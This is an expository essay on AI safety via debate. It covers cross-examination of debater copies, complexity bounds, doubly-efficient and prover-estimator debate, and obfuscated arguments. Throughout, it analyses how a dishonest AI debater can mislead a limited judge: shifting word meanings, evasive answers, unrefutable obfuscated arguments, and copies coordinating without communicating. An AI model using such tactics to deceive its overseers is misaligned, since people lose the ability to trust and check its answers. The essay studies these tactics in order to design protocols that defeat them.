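When a judge asks a dishonest debater to explain a contradiction, the debater can choose a convenient meaning for a word after seeing the attack. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem when people debated physics questions before a judge who didn't know the subject. Their remedy was a kind of cross-examination that commits debaters to a meaning before they know which one will help them. In theory, this cross-examination also greatly extends the range of questions a debate can settle.

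### One word with two meanings

Suppose a dishonest debater argues that Y is true because X is true and X implies Y. X can mean either X₁, which is true but doesn't imply Y, or X₂, which implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes that X is true, the debater says that X meant X₁. If the opponent disputes that X implies Y, the debater says that X meant X₂. Each step looks sound when the judge examines it separately, but neither reading makes both steps sound.

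One of the physics debates concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because ice now fills space below the waterline that air used to fill, but the total displacement stays the same, so nothing overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the tub overflow, but its displacement stays the same.

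These debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, and several words could be ambiguous at once, so the opponent couldn't simply ask which meaning the debater intended. A debater who answers in the middle of the debate also knows which step is under attack. Honest debaters only sometimes managed to explain the change in meaning to the judge. The judge couldn't rule against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. A commitment store doesn't help, because it records the debater's words, which stay the same when their meaning changes.

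### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater can pick any earlier claim, objection or answer and question a copy of the opponent about it. The copy is in the state the opponent was in just after writing that text. It hasn't seen any later moves, including the attack, so it is less likely than a witness in court to guess the purpose of a question. The debater can put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

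In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. There are three possible results:

- The copies say that it covers only the ice. The honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to an overflow.
- The copies say that it covers both. The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
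- The copies disagree. The honest debater shows the judge their conflicting answers.

If the copies agree, the questioning has only revealed which step to attack, and the honest debater still has to show that the step is false. If the copies disagree, the contradiction alone can decide the debate, but only because the judge follows an instruction to rule against a debater who has clearly been misleading. If the judge penalized a contradiction less than a refuted step, a dishonest debater would do better to answer inconsistently.

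This penalty can also hurt honest debaters. Suppose an honest debater's copies give an odd answer one time in twenty. If the questioner asks ten times, there is about a 40 per cent chance of getting both an odd answer and a normal one. A liar whose copies split evenly between two meanings will almost always give both in ten attempts. A judge who sees only two answers chosen by the questioner can't tell these cases apart, so it would be safer to show the judge all ten.

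### How many primes are there up to 10?

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a debater who claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The dishonest debater reaches five by counting three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". The argument fails however the debater defines "between", because including 5 counts it twice and excluding it leaves 7 as the only prime in that range.

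| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in this range | Are there two? | Does 3 + 2 give the number of primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5, up to 10 | 7 | No | Yes, if both counts are right |
| From 5 up to 10 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because it counts 5 twice |

Including or excluding 10 makes no difference, because 10 is not prime.

Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that it means more than 5 and up to 10. The honest debater therefore attacks the count of two, and the judge only has to look for primes among 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition. Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater could have waited for the objection and then chosen the definition that defeated it.

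### From PSPACE to NEXP

One question in cross-examination is enough to settle what "between" means, but cross-examination makes a bigger theoretical difference when an argument depends on more facts than anyone could write down.

Irving and colleagues proved that ordinary debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long that takes. Ordinary debate can't settle any problem outside this class. The judge reads only a short transcript, so a computer could work out who should win by trying every possible transcript and reusing the same memory each time.

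NEXP is the class of problems for which a correct "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. If a problem's description has 100 symbols, its proof might have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about a million trillion trillion. NEXP contains every problem in PSPACE, and computer scientists generally believe it contains others too.

For example, suppose a short program describes 2¹⁰⁰ numbered exams. Given the numbers of any two, it outputs whether any student is taking both. The question is whether all the exams can fit into three sessions without any student having two at once. A complete timetable would prove that they can, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

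Suppose no such timetable exists, but Alice claims that one does. In ordinary debate, Bob asks her for the session of one exam after another, and she makes up each answer to fit the ones she has already given. If four exams all clash with one another, Bob can expose her quickly, because they can't fit into three sessions. But revealing the contradiction may take far more exams than Bob can ask about before the debate ends.

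Cross-examination prevents Alice from adapting her answers to Bob's earlier questions, because Bob asks each copy of her about only one exam and no copy knows what he asked the others. If all the copies answer from the same timetable, that timetable must put two clashing exams in one session. Bob asks a different copy about each of those two exams. The judge sees that both copies gave the same session and runs the program to confirm that some student is taking both exams. If the copies don't all answer from one timetable, Bob asks different copies the same question until two of them give conflicting answers.

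Alice has effectively committed to 2¹⁰⁰ entries without writing any down, and the judge has to check only two. She bears the burden of persuasion on the whole timetable, and Bob has to produce only one clash. Barnes and colleagues use the same idea for a computation too long to write out, with intermediate states too large for the judge to read. They conclude that cross-examination raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

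This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly. As *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) explains, it means that a person with modest computing power could rely on a perfectly trained model's answers, but not that the person could verify them. If the judge must be able to verify the answers without assuming perfect play, debate can settle only a smaller class of problems.

### Writing out the whole computation

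No real debater can search through 2¹⁰⁰ exams. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore consider computations that honest debaters could carry out. Some steps may depend on human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract means what the client wanted. Their Theorem 5.3 covers any yes-or-no problem that a computation can solve in T steps, asking people questions of length l along the way. The debate has three stages:

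1. Alice writes out every step of the computation.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong and identifies the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Alice's answer is right and she has done the computation correctly, every step will pass. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps throughout would have led to the right answer. Bob can find the error by running the computation himself. The honest debater therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The costs are:

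- O(T log T) time for each honest debater.
- O(l log T) time for the judge.
- O(1) questions to human judgement.

O( ) means "at most a fixed multiple of", so O(1) means the number of questions doesn't grow with the length of the computation. If the number of steps, T, grows from a million to a billion, the debaters have over a thousand times as much work. Log T rises only from about 20 to 30, so the limit on the judge's time rises by half.

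The same paper's version without cross-examination repeatedly halves the computation, as in the count of primes. The judge has to read complete snapshots of the computer's memory, which takes O(S log T) time for a memory of S symbols. If S is 100,000 and l is 1,000, cross-examination reduces this limit by a factor of about 100.

In this protocol, Bob can use Alice's written computation instead of questioning a copy of her, because she can't change an entry after he points to it. If the disputed step is a sum, his objection is an internal critique, since the judge can show that Alice's own entries conflict. The objection is an external critique if the step reports what a person would say about a clause, because the judge then has to ask a person.

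In both cases Alice loses if Bob can point to one wrong step, even if her answer is right and the error has no effect on it. If she has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, she has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error over a million steps. The theorem guarantees a win only for a debater who makes no mistakes, so a practical version would have to let Alice correct an error or require Bob to show that it affects her answer.

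People also disagree about matters of judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol that allows for this. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and excludes one because it has a clear methodological flaw. She must estimate what share of people would agree, and she says three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate. The honest debater wins the debate at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that probability. The judge's workload stays low only if small errors in the estimates have little effect on the final answer.

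Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that accurate reports and a correct verdict don't control everything a transcript conveys. They propose a consistency check across several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. They represent a computation as a network of gates, each combining two bits (zeros or ones) into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. For about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for its output and two inputs. If every bit of a million-bit input can affect the answer, any protocol requires the judge to read at least about 20 bits.

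The same method works for any debate with a long transcript. Alice writes out the calculation that the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. However, these proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is an open question whether a judge can decide debates between real language models by reading so little. Unlike a zero or a one, a sentence taken from the middle of a long argument may also mean something different on its own. Barnes and colleagues warn that removing the context is likely to create ambiguity, so a judge of ordinary language may have to read much more.

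*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the 2023 result proves that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues had hoped, when debaters can break a computation into steps a person can judge. The result doesn't cover obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater knows there is a flaw but can't feasibly find it.

### What the debaters and judge must be able to do

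The proofs about copies assume the copies can't communicate. A developer can arrange this by running the same model again without the earlier messages, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023. But copies of one model may also coordinate without communicating, because they have the same habits. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical. Teammates lose unless they choose the same move without conferring. Any habit that helps them match each other also helps their opponents predict the move. Barnes and colleagues think the game has no stable best strategy, so training might keep changing the debaters' behaviour indefinitely.

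People can't copy themselves, so for debates between people, the same researchers proposed giving each debater a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed what he means, Bob's partner answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner then tries to tell which answer came from Bob's partner, and Alice's team wins if the guess is right. The researchers had not tested this. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with a less than even chance of winning should challenge, even without grounds.

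The NEXP proof also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows. Bob can't ask about all 2¹⁰⁰ exams, so he has to predict how Alice's copies would answer to find a clash. The shared-knowledge assumption is more plausible when both debaters are copies of one model than when they are different models. If Bob predicts wrongly, he may attack a part of the timetable that contains no clash, and Alice will win by default.

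Finally, the judge has to recognize a conflict. This is easy when one copy answers 0 and another answers 1, but harder when they answer "dog" and "canine", as one commenter observed. Another commenter suggested using only yes-or-no questions. Dishonest copies could then agree by always answering "yes", so the first commenter proposed reversing the question at random. One copy might be asked whether the animal is a dog, and another whether it is not. Yes-or-no questions make conflicts easier to see, but they limit what debaters can ask. An opponent could also still choose a question so obscure that two copies of an honest debater would disagree about it.

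### Evasive answers

A dishonest debater can try to escape the dilemma by never giving a specific answer. In one of the physics debates, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then raised a different question. A copy can also avoid answering, for example by saying that a claim is badly framed and neither true nor false.

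Barnes and colleagues answer that a debater who won't commit to a claim shouldn't be able to use it. If Alice's copy declines to say whether the auditor finished the report in March, and Alice later relies on that date, Bob can show the judge the evasive answer. This is a burden of production. An honest Alice may have good reason to reject a badly framed question, and she loses nothing by doing so unless her argument depends on the claim. Bob should rephrase the question to meet her complaint before accusing her of evasion. The judge then has to decide whether her complaint was reasonable, which is harder than noticing that two answers differ.

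The rule works less well against an evasive critic. A proposer needs specific claims to support an answer, but a critic may only need to create doubt. If Bob refuses to say whether he thinks the March date is false, he gives up only a claim he didn't need. For cross-examination to work on both sides, the critic also has to state a specific objection and answer questions about it. Barnes and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, and they expect any strategy that defeats cross-examination to combine evasion with inconsistency.

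### Can debaters learn the winning strategy?

These theorems put the limit at PSPACE for ordinary debate and NEXP for debate with cross-examination. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that these limits may not show what people could supervise, because a winning strategy may exist without the debaters being able to learn it. They also doubt that computing power will be AI's main advantage, because even a very capable machine is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the problems in these classes. It is more likely to know things about the world that people haven't learned. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* had similarly argued that proofs about perfect play can't establish the safety of machines that people can build. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a method would achieve at its best.

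Lechner and colleagues model the learning process directly. The debaters face a series of questions and don't know exactly how the judge decides. After each debate they see the verdict, but never the true answer.

In one example, a question has two possible answers, and the proposer can support either answer with one of two arguments. The first argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the critic says, while the second leads the judge to believe the critic. Suppose the critic always supports the proposer's answer. If the proposer begins with the wrong answer and the second argument, which happens a quarter of the time, the judge accepts the wrong answer. The proposer then has no reason to change, so every later answer is also wrong.

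This critic is no worse than any other by the usual standard, which is how often a critic loses in the worst case, because every critic loses every debate against a proposer who always has an unanswerable argument. Lechner and colleagues suggest penalizing critics only for losing debates they could have won. A critic trained this way always opposes the proposer in this example, and the debaters give at most 1.5 wrong answers on average, however many debates they have. But in another example, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time even under this standard, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

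Mistakes by the judge make learning even harder. Suppose debaters could learn a task after at most d wrong answers if the judge were always right. For some tasks, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of wrong answers proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to about the error rate of the labels. A judge that treats an honest slip as proof of lying may therefore harm training much more than the number of misjudged debates suggests.

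## Proofs about who must find the flaw

In the proofs about cross-examination, finding the flaw is mostly the critic's job. Alice's argument stands unless Bob, the critic, points to a step that fails. The theorems assume that he has unlimited computing power or a complete record to check, so he can always find such a step if there is one. Real debaters may have neither. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short route that another AI system could check, while a version that a person could judge would be far too long to write out.

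The debaters then have to explore the long version recursively, as they did in the count of primes. Alice splits each claim into sub-claims, and Bob picks which one to dispute. If the last claim is true, Alice wins the debate. This default works only if Bob can tell which sub-claim to pick.

### Arguments that neither debater can refute

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often exploit this default with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know the argument has a flaw, but neither can feasibly find it.

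Suppose, for example, that N is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters know from a quick test that N is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that N is prime anyway. If N were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and √N, so she divides the numbers in that interval into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

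Nine of Alice's ten claims are true. If Bob disputes one of those nine, she can defend it truthfully to the end and win. If he picks the false one, she divides that range into ten and he has to guess again. After six rounds, his chance of having picked the false claim every time is one in a million, and the remaining range is still far too large to search. In the earlier count of primes below 2⁴⁰, Bob could find the wrong half by counting both halves himself, but here he would have to factor N.

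Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. They were more concerned about physics because, as far as they could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, and these arguments looked no different from honest ones.

They also give a general recipe for defending a doubtful answer. Alice looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each of those statements in the same way. Eventually she is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily derive her answer from them.

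Formal logic shows how well this can hide a falsehood. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. Alice claims both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because a conditional with a false first part is true in standard logic. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but Bob can't tell which because he can't settle A. With slightly more complicated pairs of claims, Alice can keep splitting, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false.

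Barnes later became less sure that the recipe works for every claim. Barnes thought it plausible, in a reply to the forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) about a possible solution, that the recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized. The logical version does not settle this, because it relies on conditionals that a judge would find very strange in ordinary language.

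### Rejecting whatever nobody has checked

A judge could adopt the opposite default and reject any argument that nobody has checked completely. Obfuscated arguments would then fail, but so would honest arguments that are too long to check.

Honest arguments about the physics questions were long too. In two that Barnes and Christiano published, the debater had already made about 30 claims after expanding less than half of the argument. Even on the final claim the debaters disagreed about most, the honest debater was almost certain and the opponent gave it a 96 per cent chance. But if 30 claims must all be true and each has an independent 96 per cent chance, the argument has only a 29 per cent chance of being sound. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single physics claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

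Checking a few claims at random hardly helps. Suppose the judge thinks an argument of 1,024 claims is equally likely to be entirely sound or to have one hidden flaw, then checks ten claims and finds nothing wrong. A sound argument always passes this test, and a flawed one passes 99 per cent of the time, so the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50 to 50.2 per cent. If the judge can check nearly every claim, the debaters may as well write out their complete arguments and let a program look for errors.

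Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments differ from the reasoning that led the debater to an answer, but honest arguments can too. An expert may reach an answer by relying on years of experience, and then have to construct a much longer argument from principles the judge already accepts.

The judge could instead ask whether Bob would have found a flaw if there had been one. Mathematicians can usually tell whether a step in a short proof is wrong, so if Bob finds no error in one, that is good evidence that the proof is correct, but his failure to find a factor of N is no evidence that N is prime. Courts reason about a party's silence in the same way. However, Alice may know from experience that a mistake in her argument would be easy to spot and still be unable to convince the judge of this.

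Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. This greatly limits debate. Cross-examination extended it to NEXP in theory, but Barnes and Christiano expect it to reach only MA when debaters have limited computing power. In MA, a judge can check a complete proof of manageable length.

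### Staking the debate on one step

Debaters can prevent obfuscation by writing out the complete argument, if it is short enough. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues described such a method, which they call "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debaters and the judge. In their version for uncertain human judgements, as in the review of caffeine studies, Alice estimates the probability that a person would answer "yes" to each question, and the judge samples people's answers only if Bob disputes an estimate.

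Alice still needs a definite answer to each question before she can continue. Each debater therefore asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Neither debater can control the result alone. Alice records "yes" if the result is no greater than her probability. For example, if she estimates a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a serious flaw in a study, and the result is 0.3, she records the study as flawed and leaves it out.

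At each step, Bob can let the estimate pass or stop the debate and dispute only that estimate. If he never stops the debate, Alice's final answer stands.

The default favours Alice, but Bob can meet his burden because he can see every step and only has to predict how people would answer. If he objects to a step where Alice's estimate is accurate, he loses the whole debate, so he has no reason to object to sound steps just to cause delay. The default matters even more after training, when the developer runs the debate without consulting anyone and trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

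A long argument can still go wrong through errors that are each too small to dispute. Suppose Alice's answer is "yes" only if 1,000 questions all receive a "yes", and a person would say "yes" to each with 99.9 per cent probability. The chance that all 1,000 receive a "yes" is about 37 per cent. If Alice reports 100 per cent for each question, every estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, but her final answer is certain to be "yes".

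The theorem excludes such cases with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small errors can add up. Let O stand for people's true probabilities of answering "yes" to each question z, and let O′ stand for any other set of probabilities. A computation M is K-Lipschitz if, for every input,

|P(M says yes under O) − P(M says yes under O′)| ≤ K × the largest difference between O and O′ on any question.

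In the example with 1,000 questions, an error of 0.001 changes the result by 0.63, so K is at least 630. If the computation instead copied the answer to one question picked at random, the same error would change the result by at most 0.001, and K would be 1.

The number of people the judge has to ask grows with K² but not with the length of the argument, T. In the worst case, K is proportional to T, and sampling one step takes more work than checking the whole argument. The method saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T. With the constants in the 2023 protocol, the judge needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question even when K = 1, because the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600. The theorem therefore describes how the workload grows, but a practical version would have to tolerate much larger errors.

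Writing everything out also takes a lot of work. A programmer defending a large software change this way would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any possible objection in advance. If that is too much to write, the debaters have to return to recursion.

### Estimating where a flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who answers a yes-or-no question and breaks her argument into sub-claims. Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. In the corrected version of July 2026, the debate works like this:

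1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
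4. The protocol draws a truth value for each sub-claim from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks the sub-claim to pursue, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

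Let p be Bob's probability for the current claim. Let v be 1 if the draw makes that claim true and 0 if it doesn't. Let s be +1 if Alice says that p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she says it is about right. With k rounds still to go, Alice receives

s(v − p)/ρᵏ,

where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the designer chooses. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Because k falls by one each round, the stakes rise by a factor of ρ.

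Suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0.2, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob then gives accurate estimates for the sub-claims and they imply a probability of 0.9 for the original claim, Alice gains an average of 0.7 times the stakes for that round. Bob can avoid this loss by keeping his new estimates consistent with the old one, but then at least one of the new estimates must also be wrong. Alice pursues the worst of them, and Bob faces the same choice again with higher stakes. If he remains consistent to the end, the human judge exposes his error.

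This method combines internal and external critique. Until the last round, Alice can gain only from an inconsistency between Bob's estimates. The last round compares an estimate with a judgement that does not depend on either debater. Unlike the earlier methods, this one tests the critic's estimates as well as the proposer's claims.

The example of N shows why Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He knows that N is not prime, so he gives Alice's answer a probability of zero. When she lists ten ranges, he says that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to do so. He therefore gives each of her claims that a range contains no factor a 90 per cent chance of being true. These claims can't all be true, so his estimates are consistent with the zero he gave her answer, and Alice gains nothing.

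She picks a range, perhaps the seventh, and bets that 90 per cent is too low. In nine cases out of ten, that range contains no factor and she eventually gains 0.1; in the tenth, it contains one and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She can do better only if she knows something about where the factor is. If neither debater can locate the flaw, Bob has the advantage, which reverses the default in ordinary recursive debate.

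This depends on Alice not knowing more than Bob. If she had made N herself by multiplying two primes, she could choose a range she knew was empty, say that 90 per cent was too low, and win every time. When a commenter raised this problem, Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have access to the same heuristics. He thought that giving Bob access to Alice's reasoning might help, but that a stronger or very different model could still hide things from him.

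Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a strategy for giving probabilities that Alice can almost never tell from the truth. They construct it by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them each time Alice can detect an error. Nobody could run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. But it needs so few corrections that a fairly small program could contain the finished strategy. The program's size grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. For ten sub-claims, this factor alone is about a billion, so the theorem treats q as a small fixed number.

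Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so the guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. If Alice can give suitable honest arguments for nearly all questions, she answers nearly all of them correctly at every such equilibrium. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. Guan and Hou (2026) tried something similar with small language models in *When Debate Fails*, but the debaters did not learn their roles, so the experiment could not test whether the method resists obfuscation.

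### A proposer's duty to argue robustly

Bob's honest strategy against an obfuscated argument would also work dishonestly against a sound one. Suppose Alice presents a correct proof with 100 steps. Bob falsely states that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. These estimates are consistent with his claim that the conclusion is false, and each is only one percentage point too low. Alice knows every step is correct, but proving any one of them correct gains her just 0.01 before the increase in stakes.

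To rule this out, the theorem requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its sub-claims can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρε, even if the errors are related. The 100-step proof has ρ = 100, since errors of 0.01 can change its conclusion from certainly true to certainly false.

Suppose Alice supports her conclusion with 99 studies, all of them sound, and needs only a majority of them to be right. To make the conclusion false, Bob must claim that at least 50 are wrong. However he distributes the errors, at least one of his estimates must be off by 50/99, or about 0.5. Alice picks that study and gains 50 times as much as she could from the proof. Here ρ is about 2.

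Stability is also why the stakes rise by a factor of ρ. If the argument is ρ-stable, an error of 0.8 in Bob's estimate for the main claim requires an error of at least 0.8/ρ in some sub-claim. For ρ = 4, he could reduce the error to 0.2 in the next round and 0.05 in the one after. But the stakes rise from 1 to 4 to 16, so he loses 0.8 if the error is exposed in any of these rounds.

Alice's burden of production is therefore heavier than in ordinary debate. She needs to support her conclusion well enough that it would hold despite a few mistakes, even if she made none. For a software change, she could supply tests that together show the code works even if a few of them are unreliable. Researchers who combine many scientific studies do something similar when they leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

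If Alice has only a fragile argument for a correct answer, she may be unable to win with it, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain from a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety".

Barnes thought this left the original problem unsolved. A judge could always avoid false acceptances by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was recognizing honest arguments that also looked obfuscated. Mathematical proofs are not stable, nor are other arguments that need every step to be correct. Irving agreed. The protocol still improves on ignoring doubtful arguments, because it gives Alice a precise condition to try to meet, and a developer can see from her low average reward when training has failed.

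It is unclear how often honest debaters can meet the condition. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that honest debaters can meet it if there are enough independent pieces of evidence for each basic claim. Twenty studies that all rely on the same faulty survey would not count as independent, since one mistake could invalidate all of them. The protocol does not check for independence, and a human judge might not notice the connection. Judges can also be biased. One commenter imagined people who always find pessimistic claims less likely. Alice could word her sub-claims to exploit this bias. Bob would then lose whether he predicted the biased answers or the true ones, because the biased answers would not be consistent with one another.

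### Losing for a fragile argument

Under the rules that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, fragile arguments lose by default, and Bob doesn't have to estimate probabilities. Alice says whether each of her sub-claims is true, and her answers must imply her claim under a rule the debaters have agreed on, such as a majority vote. If Bob can't show that small errors in her answers could overturn the conclusion, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. A person judges the last sub-claim.

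Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on a subject support her claim, which needs a majority. If the claim is false, no more than half of them support it, so she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. All of these are among the two thirds that she counted as support. If Bob picks one of the supporting papers at random, his chance of finding a false report is at least

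(1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice misreported. If he checked ten papers picked at random, with replacement, he would find at least one false report 94 per cent of the time.

In the earlier case of 50 supporting papers out of 99, Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the one false report that overturns the majority with one pick. If he picks ten different supporting papers, he will still miss it 80 per cent of the time.

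Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, which they also call ρ. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would overturn her conclusion if they were all wrong. To find ρ, Bob gives each answer i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and he makes the total of all the weights as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over the answers in B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B.

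If Alice claims 66 papers out of 99, at least 17 reports would have to be false to change the majority. Bob gives each of the 66 supporting papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or just under 4. If she claims 50 out of 99, each supporting paper is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

Bob also uses the weights to choose an answer, picking each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would overturn it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. He can calculate the probabilities from the structure of her argument alone, without knowing whether any of her answers is true.

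The corrected version of prover-estimator debate uses an equivalent definition of stability, so the two protocols suit the same kinds of argument. In prover-estimator debate, a fragile argument gives Alice little chance to gain from Bob's errors, whereas in this protocol she loses as soon as Bob shows that ρ is above the designer's limit.

Each further level of splitting multiplies the work. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, three levels of splitting produce 99³ = 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4 at each level, Bob has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of reaching a false final claim. A dishonest Alice could therefore win most debates, so the developer has to repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. About 190 repetitions would expose a wrong answer 95 per cent of the time. Raising the limit on ρ to 10 would allow more fragile arguments, but the chance of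 exposing a wrong answer in a single debate could fall to 1 in 1,000.

If Alice can find robust arguments and answer every sub-claim correctly, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with the right answer wins every debate. If her answer is wrong, an honest Bob can expose it with near certainty by repeating the debate, using the same procedure against every opponent. Li and colleagues say that training is much more stable in practice when it aims at dominant strategies rather than a Stackelberg equilibrium. Their guarantee also holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions.

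The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly rules against an honest Alice in 1 per cent of debates. Over 190 debates, she has an 85 per cent chance of losing at least once, and the developer rejects her answer after a single loss. The developer could instead reject an answer only if Alice loses unusually often. But a dishonest Alice may lose as few as 1.6 per cent of debates, which would be hard to distinguish from an honest Alice's 1 per cent. Arguments with many levels therefore require either a very reliable judge or a lower limit on ρ.

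### How many checks any protocol needs

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose an argument has d levels, each with a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Even if Bob and the judge work together, see the whole argument and question Alice as much as they like, they need a number of human judgements proportional to ρᵈ to decide reliably whether her answer is right. In the example with ρᵈ = 64, they need at least 52 judgements to be right 90 per cent of the time. This limit applies to both people's actual answers and Bob's predictions of them, so a better-trained Bob can't avoid it simply by asking fewer people.

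To see why, suppose Bob and the judge make fewer checks than this. Then some set of final claims must be important enough to overturn the conclusion but unlikely to come up in their checks. If the answers to those claims changed, the right verdict would change too, but Bob and the judge would usually see the same evidence as before.

The result assumes that each final claim depends on the answer to a different question. If they all depended on the same one, a single answer would settle them all. It also treats human judgement as a black box, so Bob and the judge can ask questions but can't examine how people arrive at their answers. Computer scientists have much more powerful methods for checking a computation when they know exactly how it works. To use them here, someone would have to read human judgement like a program, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They suggest that a weaker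 assumption about how people judge might still allow a better protocol. Another possibility is to exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol barely uses.

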